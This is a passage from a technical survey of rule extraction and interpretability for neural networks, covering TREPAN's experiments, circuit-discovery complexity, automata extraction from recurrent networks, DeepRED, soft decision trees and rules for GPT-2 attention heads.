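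Bshouty's method can efficiently learn any decision tree over true-or-false inputs, as long as it has access to the output for any input it selects. Rule extraction meets this condition because the network can be run on any input. However, the method produces a three-layer logic circuit instead of a tree. Its running time also depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, even if a much smaller tree would approximate it well.

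A result by Kearns and Mansour is closer to how TREPAN works, because it applies to common tree-learning programs and to numerical features. These programs can reach any level of accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test predicts slightly better than chance. Parity doesn't meet this condition when each test checks only one input, because no such test predicts better than chance when all input combinations are equally common. Even when the condition holds, the result doesn't guarantee that the tree will be small or found efficiently.

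The PAC guarantees also require inputs drawn from the real distribution. TREPAN draws its artificial inputs from an estimate of that distribution, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to them. Unlabeled real inputs would be enough, because the network can label them.

Craven's main reservation was that these theories concern accuracy, while rule extraction also needs descriptions short enough to read. He thought a variant called agnostic learning was more suitable, because it doesn't assume that a description of the permitted kind can match the network exactly.

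### Finding and checking circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, such as the MLP blocks of transformers. Its main definition of a circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that matches it on a single input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Researchers can efficiently translate the single-input problem into a logic formula and give it to a SAT solver, a type of program that often handles large formulas well. They have no such translation for the every-input problem. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small does not remove the difficulty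 in general, and neither does accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Adolfi and colleagues found an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Suppose we remove neurons in a fixed order until none are left. If the full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, some removal must make the answer wrong. We can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range to search, which takes about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons. But the circuit left just before that removal may also contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

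Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to compare different meanings of "minimal". Six units feed an output that is on when an odd number of them are on:

| Unit | On when |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 is true |
| v2, v3 | x1 is true |
| v4, v5 | exactly one of x1 and x2 is true |
| v6 | never |

Units v2 and v3 cancel out, as do v4 and v5, so the output is on exactly when x2 is true. Unit v1 alone would be enough. But a search that removes one unit at a time can discard only v6 and keeps the other five, because removing any of them leaves half of a cancelling pair or removes v1 itself. ACDC also removes parts one at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that this helps explain why such searches sometimes return circuits with unnecessary parts.

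Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding parts to a working circuit never stops it from working, a one-at-a-time search always ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed. The example does not meet this condition, because adding v2 to v1 breaks the circuit. Even when the condition holds, a smaller circuit made of different parts may exist.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

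An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy across all 16.8 million possible inputs.

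| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking every trio | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof works because the attention head takes a weighted average of information about the numbers. If the model is right on the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on inputs that combine them. With 20 numbers per input instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ possible inputs but still at most 262,144 trios to check, and the work per trio would grow only with the square of the input's length. Knowing how the model works therefore keeps the amount of checking from growing exponentially with input length, which is the most encouraging result here for explaining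 larger models.

Shorter proofs lose accuracy because they must use the worst case for anything they leave out. If a calculation ignores 100 small effects, each either 1 or −1, their total could be as high as 100. If the effects are independent, a typical total is only about 10, but a proof that leaves out how they combine must still allow for 100. Gallant's interval method rejected valid rules for the same reason.

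In one case, Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately. The guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, larger models could be predictable in practice and still have no short proof of good performance. Their evidence comes from models with one attention layer and no MLP blocks.

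### Whether trained networks are worst cases

None of these hardness results shows that a typical trained network is hard to explain. A proof that a problem is hard needs only one family of hard cases, and Wurm constructs networks from logic formulas instead of training them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence suggests otherwise. They point to searches that return circuits with unnecessary parts or circuits that stop matching the model on new inputs. This evidence is fairly weak because the search methods could be causing these problems. In the six-unit example, a one-at-a-time search performs badly even though the best circuit has only one unit.

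Hadad and colleagues tested the question more directly on small image-recognition networks. They compared circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs with circuits proven to match it on a set of images under every change up to a small, fixed size.

| Data set | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that passed the proof test | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
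| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, so these networks did contain small, reliable circuits. The main drawback of proof was the time it took, since sampling took less than half a second on average. Hadad and colleagues also used a solver for an NP-complete problem to calculate the smallest possible circuit size. In some runs, the simpler search had already found a circuit of that size.

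These results support the view that worst-case proofs can be too pessimistic about trained networks. But the guarantees hold only for inputs close to the chosen images. The networks are also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

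## Experiments on networks of the 1990s

Worst-case proofs don't establish how well extraction works on the networks people actually train. The best evidence from the 1990s comes from Craven's thesis, which he described as the most extensive test of a rule-extraction method up to that time. He tried TREPAN, his tree-building method, on eight problems, but acknowledged that this tested scalability only indirectly, through the variety of the problems and the size of some of the networks.

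### Six classification tasks

Six of the problems were classification tasks:

- **Heart disease:** diagnose a patient from 13 features (303 patients).
- **Voting:** predict the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 15 votes (435 members).
- **Promoters:** recognise a promoter from the letters at 57 positions in a DNA sequence (468 sequences).
- **NETtalk:** predict the stress assigned to a letter from a seven-letter window of English text (5,438 examples).
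- **Protein coding:** decide whether a stretch of DNA encodes a protein, given which of the 64 three-letter DNA "words" it contains (20,000 examples).
- **Telephone faults:** diagnose a fault in a local telephone line from 23 features (2,686 examples).

Craven chose tasks on which networks predicted better than trees learned directly from the data, because otherwise there would be little reason to extract anything from the networks. He used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For protein coding he used four parts.

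The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 hidden units. The telephone task instead used ensembles, each of which combined the predictions of 20 networks. TREPAN used at least 10,000 cases to choose each test, and its trees could have up to 31 tests.

In the results below, "parameters" means the average number of weights and threshold terms. C4.5 is a widely used program that learns decision trees directly from data.

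| Task | Parameters | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 267 | 96.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Voting | 673 | 96.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Promoters | 2,277 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| NETtalk | 2,342 | 91.0% | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% |
| Protein coding | 2,641 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 89.3% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

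TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on four. TREPAN's trees kept between 43 and 87 per cent of the network's advantage in accuracy over C4.5.

The fidelity scores are harder to compare across tasks, because two accurate models have to agree most of the time. On the voting task, the network was right in 92.2 per cent of cases and the tree in 91.3 per cent, so they had to agree in at least 83.5 per cent even if they never made the same mistake. The telephone ensembles were wrong in 34.7 per cent of cases, but the trees disagreed with them in only 10.7 per cent, so the trees must have reproduced the ensembles' wrong answers in at least 24 per cent of all cases. A fidelity of 89.3 per cent on the telephone task is arguably better evidence of imitation than 96.8 per cent on voting.

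Craven measured a tree's size in two ways, by counting its tests and by counting the conditions in those tests. A test such as "at least 3 of these 10" has ten conditions. C4.5's tests have one condition each, so the two counts are the same for its trees.

| Task | TREPAN tests | TREPAN conditions | C4.5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Voting | 11.5 | 29.7 | 11.2 |
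| Promoters | 11.7 | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| NETtalk | 26.2 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Protein coding | 9.0 | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Telephone faults | 9.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 |

The two counts can differ greatly. One of the protein-coding trees printed in the thesis has two tests, but the first lists 13 DNA words that must be present or absent, and the second lists 28.

### Trading size for fidelity

On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as Craven let the tree grow, so the limit of 31 tests reduced it. The limit also affected accuracy. His improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from data, reached 85.3 per cent, significantly better than TREPAN's 83.9 per cent, but its trees averaged 137 tests and 258 conditions. A tree needs extra branches to handle the many exceptions in English spelling.

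A comparison with an earlier experiment shows the same trade-off in another form. Craven and Shavlik had run TREPAN on four of the six tasks, limiting it to 15 tests and using at least 1,000 cases to choose each one. The networks were probably the same in both experiments, since their accuracy was the same.

| Task | Fidelity, earlier | Fidelity, thesis | Conditions, earlier | Conditions, thesis |
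|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 20.8 | 29.7 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 36.0 | 70.5 |

Fidelity improved on every task, but the average number of tests hardly changed and stayed below 12. The trees grew because individual tests became longer. For promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the number of conditions more than quadrupled. The higher limit on tests probably wasn't the main cause, since the average tree had far fewer tests than even the old limit allowed. The thesis version of TREPAN also used ten times as many cases and searched more widely for m-of-n tests, and either change could have led it to accept more conditions.

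### Evidence spread over many inputs

Larger trees did not always improve fidelity. On the promoter task, it levelled off below 90 per cent. Craven attributes this to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which made a decision tree poorly suited to describing them. In one of the printed trees, the first test is whether at least 4 of 10 listed letters are in place, and three later tests list 15, 17 and 18 more.

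Rule extraction could be difficult even for networks without hidden units. Each promoter network had 228 inputs, four for each position. Given the average number of units (238.5) and parameters (2,277.2), four of the ten networks must have had no hidden units. Such a network is a single weighted sum, which is easy to write down. But the sum has a different weight for each letter at each position, while an m-of-n test counts all its conditions equally, so a tree needs several such tests to approximate the sum.

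M-of-n tests were still far better than single-condition tests or conjunctive rules. When Craven restricted TREPAN to tests with one condition, even its much larger trees were less faithful to the promoter networks than a tree with a single m-of-n test. Craven and Shavlik reported that methods limited to conjunctive rules typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

C4.5's promoter trees had seven conditions on average and TREPAN's had more than 105, but the difference in accuracy (85.0 and 87.4 per cent respectively) was not statistically significant. The extra conditions therefore brought little benefit to someone who only wanted a readable classifier.

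### Misleading artificial inputs

The telephone ensembles had by far the most parameters and almost the lowest fidelity, but this may not have been a failure to scale. When Craven repeated the extraction using only real examples labelled by the ensemble, fidelity rose from 89.3 per cent to over 95 per cent. Many features in this task depend on one another, so TREPAN's artificial inputs were often unrealistic.

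Removing the artificial inputs clearly reduced fidelity for heart disease, NETtalk and promoters, but made little difference for voting or protein coding. Without them, fidelity for heart disease and promoters often fell as the tree grew and real examples ran short.

Craven also tested the safeguard that re-estimates the frequency of each value at new leaves. It made almost no difference on any of the six tasks, including telephone faults, where dependencies between features did the most damage. But when TREPAN treated all values as equally likely instead of estimating their frequencies, fidelity dropped on three tasks, dramatically so on telephone faults.

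### An exchange-rate network

Craven obtained his other two networks from researchers who had trained them without planning to extract rules. One, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. It started with 69 inputs and 15 hidden units, and pruning during training left 20 inputs in use. The network predicted the size of the change, but TREPAN had to describe only whether it predicted a rise or a fall.

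The first test in the tree brought fidelity close to 80 per cent, and further tests hardly improved it. The final tree had five tests and 14 conditions. It predicted the direction correctly on 60.6 per cent of the 216 held-out days, compared with 61.6 per cent for the network and 52.8 per cent for C4.5. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a later article on the same experiment, describes the tree as equal to the network in predictive accuracy. The network was right on only about two more days out of 216. But a fidelity of 80 per cent means that the two models gave opposite predictions on about 43 days. Each was right on about half of those days, so their overall accuracy was almost identical.

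Craven argued that most of the disagreements were unimportant. The network's predictions clustered around zero, so a tiny change could turn "up" into "down", and the tree could not follow all these reversals. To see whether the tree had captured the larger movements, he simulated trading on each model's predictions. The extracted tree's profits closely followed the network's throughout the test period, while the best conventional tree earned about ten percentage points less. This supports his explanation, but only for one series of 216 days, in which a few large movements can greatly affect total profit.

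### An elevator controller

Craven could check more directly which disagreements mattered in the second network. Crites and Barto had trained it to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, where it outperformed the best hand-designed methods. It had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs, and therefore about 1,000 parameters. The outputs estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, based on how long passengers would have to wait. The controller chose the action with the higher value.

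TREPAN learned from 16,623 decisions that the network made during 30 simulated hours when all the passengers were travelling down. The resulting tree had four tests and 14 conditions, and it agreed with the network on 89.4 per cent of new decisions in the same kind of traffic. It was just as faithful in traffic that TREPAN had not seen, agreeing on 90.8 per cent of decisions with passengers travelling both ways and 91.9 per cent with twice as much upward traffic.

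In a random sample of decisions, almost all the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred where the network's two estimates were nearly equal. When the estimates were far apart, the tree nearly always gave the same action as the network. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for the close decisions.

This result is the best evidence in the thesis that a very short description can capture the important part of a network's behaviour. It also shows that a fidelity score can be misleadingly low, since a disagreement over a near-tie lowers it as much as a serious mistake does. However, the experiment compared only single decisions. Each stop affects where the cars and passengers will be later, so small differences could add up, and Craven does not report a test in which the tree controlled the elevators.

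### TREPAN against a decompositional method

Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined MofN with soft weight-sharing, which encourages weights to form groups during training. They called the extracted rules reasonably comprehensible. In his thesis, Craven compared this combination with TREPAN on two tasks, applying both methods to the same networks.

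| | NETtalk: MofN | NETtalk: TREPAN | Promoters: MofN | Promoters: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Conditions | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

The decompositional method's fidelity was only 0.6 percentage points below TREPAN's on NETtalk and 2.4 points below on promoters, where the difference was statistically significant. But its NETtalk description was nine times as long as TREPAN's, and its average rule had nearly 38 conditions, which is hard to reconcile with "reasonably comprehensible". Since both methods described the same networks almost equally well, most of that length came from the method and not from what the networks computed.

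The two descriptions were the same size on promoters, so decompositional rules are not always longer. A function that depends on many inputs can require a long description from either method.

Soft weight-sharing itself contributed little. Craven found that it made almost no difference on promoters. On NETtalk, it reduced the number of conditions in MofN's rules by 9 or 15 per cent, from 724.5 for ordinary networks to either 661.9 or 616.1, as his tables give both figures.

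### The price of exact rules

All of these descriptions were approximate. Thrun's robot-arm rules, by contrast, had to match the network exactly. The network had only about 50 parameters, but 10,000 rules still left some positions uncovered.

The first ten rules added about 3 percentage points of coverage each. Each rule between the 1,000th and the 10,000th added about 0.0025 points, some 1,200 times less. The rules could be simple away from the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. One began with ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each of the arm's five joints, and Thrun's method removed eight of them.

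The same method found compact rules for networks trained on the MONK's problems, a set of small artificial benchmarks, so exactness does not always require a long description. The robot-arm network had about a twentieth as many parameters as the elevator controller, for which four tests were enough to reach 90 per cent fidelity. Coverage and fidelity are different measures, but most of the robot-arm rules covered the last part of the input space, which an approximate method can get slightly wrong.

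### Whether larger networks were harder to describe

Across Craven's six classification tasks, fidelity did not fall steadily as the number of parameters rose. The two smallest sets of networks had the highest fidelity, but the protein-coding networks scored higher than the smaller promoter and NETtalk networks. The rank correlation between parameters and fidelity is −0.54, where −1 would mean that fidelity fell with every increase in size. With only six tasks, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Using the telephone score obtained without artificial inputs weakens the correlation further.

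The elevator and exchange-rate networks don't fit a simple trend either. Both had roughly 1,000 parameters before any pruning, yet fidelity was about 90 per cent for one and 80 per cent for the other. The clearest causes of low fidelity were the limit on tree size, the form of the tests, unrealistic artificial inputs, and predictions close to a tie.

However, these experiments cannot rule out an effect of network size, because the tasks differed in much more than their networks. A proper test would train networks of several sizes on the same task and extract a description from each. Craven varied the number of hidden units only to find the best predictor, so his experiments did not directly test his claim that decompositional rules grow with the network even when the function stays the same. The long NETtalk rules are consistent with that claim.

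The range of sizes was also small. Even the telephone ensemble had only 20 networks, averaging about 540 parameters each. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model in which researchers have traced circuits, has more than 700,000 times as many parameters as the whole ensemble.

TREPAN also had an advantage unrelated to the number of parameters. A specialist could recognise almost every input, such as a vote, a DNA letter or a medical test result, so the conditions in its trees were built from inputs that already had a meaning. A tree whose conditions referred to the brightness of single pixels could be just as short and faithful, but would explain much less.

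## Rule extraction tried on recurrent and deep networks

Craven's experiments could not separate the effect of a network's size from that of its task. Later work on recurrent networks came closer, because researchers extracted descriptions from networks of very different sizes that had learned tasks of similar difficulty. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, computing new activations for its hidden units from each symbol and the previous activations. These activations, called the network's state, hold everything it retains about the sequence so far.

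A finite automaton is a natural description of such a network. Like the network, it reads one symbol at a time, but it has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Two states are enough to tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, because the automaton only has to switch states at each 1. This is the parity function, which takes more than half a million conjunctive rules for 20 inputs.

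### Dividing up a network's states

Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992) by dividing each hidden unit's range into q equal parts. With N hidden units, this gives qᴺ regions, and each region the network visits becomes a state of the automaton. Starting from the region that contains the network's initial state, they fed in each symbol and recorded which region the network entered next. They then used a standard algorithm to merge states that behave identically on all further input.

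They tried this on strings from a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. Networks with six or ten hidden units learned to classify the strings. Different values of q produced different automata, many with more than 100 states, so they favoured small automata that appeared repeatedly. One with ten states appeared for q = 2, 3 and 4 in a six-unit network and for q = 2 in a ten-unit network. It was identical to the automaton that had generated the strings.

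The networks usually misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings with up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made no errors. In Zhou's terms, the automaton was more accurate than the network but not perfectly faithful to it. The two are likely to diverge further on long strings. Omlin and Giles (1996) explain in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that the activations representing a state in a trained network can become unstable as a string gets longer.

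Omlin and Giles also showed how to prevent this. They set the weights of a network with 101 hidden units to encode a 100-state automaton, using one unit per state and one for the answer. With large enough weights, the network made no errors on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Dividing each unit's range in half would create 2¹⁰¹ possible regions, but this network would visit only about 100 of them. The size of the description therefore depends on how many distinct states the network uses, not directly on how many units it has.

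### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that an extracted automaton may reflect how a researcher divides up the network's states more than it reflects the network. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and states with similar activations may not meet this condition.

Kolen's example is a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He ran it from 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some runs were producing A and others B, and by the fiftieth the points had spread across the full range of states the network settles into. Smaller regions only delay this separation. With an extraction method, the same region would appear to lead to different places at different times, as if by chance, although the network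 is deterministic.

He also argued that the observer's choices can determine what type of machine a system seems to be. Suppose someone watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of almost the same length. No finite automaton can recognise the sequences from wheels of every speed, because it would need to count the r's without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce sequences of an even more complex class.

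These examples prove that extraction can produce an illusory automaton, but not that Giles and colleagues extracted one. They extracted the same ten-state automaton from two networks and with several values of q, so it was probably not an accident of one partition. However, they had to set aside many other automata to find it, and could confirm their choice only because they had the correct answer. Kolen accepted that his objection may not matter to people who only want the automaton and will discard the network.

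Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learned languages no finite automaton can recognize. Any finite automaton extracted from such a network can only approximate it.

### Using counterexamples to find the states

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's outputs to decide which states to keep. Its method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question, whether a particular string belongs to a language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network on a string answers the first kind. To answer the second, the method compares the proposed automaton with a rough one obtained by dividing up the network's states.

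If the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method usually splits one region in two and compares again.

This partly answers Kolen's objection, because a poor partition can no longer add unnecessary states to the final automaton. Every state reflects a difference in the network's behavior on actual strings. The method still cannot guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on all strings.

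Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, with a 30-second time limit. Each network had learned a different language, defined by a random ten-state automaton with a three-letter alphabet.

| Hidden size | States in the three extracted automata | Average agreement on strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 99.9% |
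| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9% |

A tenfold increase in hidden size did not make the descriptions longer or less faithful. On the same networks, the older method of dividing every unit's range in half had not finished after 1,000 seconds, often produced more than 60,000 states, and covered almost none of the strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks had short descriptions, so the enormous ones came from the extraction method. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used another method to extract faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose automata have at most five states.

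Languages with nested brackets are harder, because a finite automaton can track nesting only to a fixed depth. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU trained to recognise balanced brackets, nearly every counterexample increased the depth the automaton could handle by one. The final automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

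The method failed on an LSTM, another common type of recurrent network, trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states but classified the training strings hardly better than random.

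In this case, extraction failed on both fidelity and description size, although the vocabulary of single characters remained readable. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. The intended language was simple, so the complexity came from the particular solution the network learned, and perfect test accuracy did not reveal it.

### Merging rules through several layers

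Deep feedforward networks have no repeating step for an automaton to describe, so a decompositional method has to combine separate rules for every layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), presented a method for this and knew of no earlier extraction algorithm that anyone had tested on deep networks. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in every layer.
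2. Learn a decision tree that predicts an output from the last hidden layer.
3. Take each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", and learn another tree that predicts it from the layer before.
4. Repeat until the conditions refer only to the inputs.
5. Substitute each layer's rules into those of the next, removing contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

The trees set the thresholds, so DeepRED does not have to treat hidden units as either on or off. Zilke and colleagues tested it with various settings on five networks.

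| Task | Units in each layer | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (1 or another digit) | 784, 10, 5, 2 | 4 of 21 |
| Letter recognition | 16, 40, 30, 26 | 26 of 36 |
| Artificial task I | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial task II | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 23 of 36 |
| Parity of eight inputs | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 12 of 12 |

Of the 65 runs that failed, 54 exceeded the memory limit of about 10 gigabytes, mostly while merging large numbers of intermediate rules. The other 11 took more than 24 hours. DeepRED could process the digit network only after pruning had removed some of its inputs.

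The size of the intermediate description was the first obstacle, even though the networks were small. The digit network had about 7,900 weights, fewer than Craven's telephone ensembles. The network for artificial task I had only 110, yet its runs failed more often than those for the letter network, which had 2,620. This may be partly because artificial task I depends on whether one numerical input is greater than another, a relation that TREPAN's trees could not capture exactly either.

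Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a pedagogical method, which trained an ordinary decision tree on the network's outputs. On artificial task I, DeepRED's best rules were more faithful to the network and much shorter. On artificial task II, which suits decision trees better, the pedagogical method's rules were more faithful and shorter.

The benefit of DeepRED's access to the network's hidden units is clearest on parity. The pedagogical method never did better than chance. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from only 150 of the 256 possible inputs, because it could learn the function in parts. With four inputs, for example, the strings 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of the first two inputs and every combination of the last two. If the network has a hidden unit for each pair, a method with access to those units could learn what both do from these four examples.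 However, Zilke and colleagues built the parity network by hand, and training might not produce such a convenient structure.

Even these perfect rules were unreadable, because there were 128 of them with eight conditions each. No complete list of conjunctive rules for parity can be shorter. But parity can also be computed in seven steps that each check whether exactly one of two values is true. Each step needs two rules with two conditions each, so the whole description has 28 conditions instead of 1,024. Merging the layers removed the intermediate concepts that made this shorter description possible.

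In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz later retrained deep networks to make extraction easier. Craven's objection to special training also applies to their method.

### Why rules about pixels are unreadable

The digit network's inputs were the pixels of small images, which created a further problem. A condition on the brightness of one pixel is precise, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about why an image shows a 1.

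A poor vocabulary makes a description longer as well as harder to interpret. Suppose a network looks for a vertical stroke five pixels long anywhere in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The stroke can start in 24 rows and 28 columns, so a complete list of rules over individual pixels needs 672 conjunctive rules with a total of 3,360 conditions. The list would match the network exactly, but a reader would have to notice that all the rules describe the same shape. With "contains a vertical stroke" as a condition, one rule would be enough.

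Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, avoided single-pixel conditions by letting every test in a tree consider the whole image. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

σ(w·x + b),

where x is the list of pixel values, w has a weight for each pixel, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every digit, and the tree answers with the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the correct answers and the network's predictions.

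| Task | Depth | Tree trained on data alone | Tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter recognition | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

These figures measure accuracy; Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity. Training the tree on the network's predictions closed about half the gap between the ordinary tree and the network on digits, but only about a sixth of it on letters. The letter tree was still 14.9 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble, so the two must have disagreed on at least 14.9 per cent of the test cases. On letters, where the inputs were numerical measurements of each letter rather than pixels, fidelity was the first thing to fail.

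The digit tree was more faithful but very large. A tree of depth 8 has 255 tests, with about 200,000 pixel weights in total. Explaining a single answer takes eight tests and 6,272 weights.

Viewing the weights of a test as an image sometimes helps people understand it. In a smaller digit tree, one test distinguishes 3s from 8s using the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In Connect Four, the first test separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But these are Frosst and Hinton's own interpretations, and they did not check whether other people could use the images to predict the tree's answers.

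"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" proposes the tree as a replacement for the network, so the tree's lower fidelity matters less than its lower accuracy. The tree is less useful for explaining the original network, because it works "in a completely different way".

### Rules for attention in GPT-2

Language models take text as input, so rules extracted from them can at least start from words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. The rules describe the model's attention heads. Attribution graphs usually leave the behaviour of these heads unexplained because they freeze the attention patterns.

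They used sparse autoencoders to find features (learned directions of activity) before and after each head, then looked for three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates an output feature when one input feature appears somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the output feature when a distractor is present. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
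- A counting rule depends on how often something appears.

The method gives each possible skip-gram rule two scores, both calculated from the model's weights. One measures how strongly the later feature attends to the earlier one, and the other measures how much the earlier feature promotes the output feature. Because 24,576 input features form about 604 million pairs, the method keeps only the 100 earlier features that most promote the output feature, pairs each with the 100 later features that attend to it most, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs.

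About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict when most output features were active. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions were less accurate. Absence rules were common even in the first layer. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a distractor as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. For example, one feature responded to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appeared. Adding distractors to the start of a text reduced the activity of first-layer features, which confirmed the effect.

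The test of the skip-gram rules was lenient. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all, so it included few near misses. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that predicting only whether a feature is active discards information about how active it is. Only 5 to 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, so a rule could omit an important exception and still score well.

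The most immediate obstacle to explaining the whole model this way is the size of the description. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers learned 2,048 output features for each. At 100 rules per feature, the first layer would need about 2.5 million rules and all the attention layers together about 29 million, not counting the MLP blocks.

Rules for the first layer can refer directly to words, but rules for later layers refer to learned features that someone still has to interpret. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules only against individual features, so their results do not show what share of the model's final predictions the rules could reproduce.

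### Turning small transformers into programs

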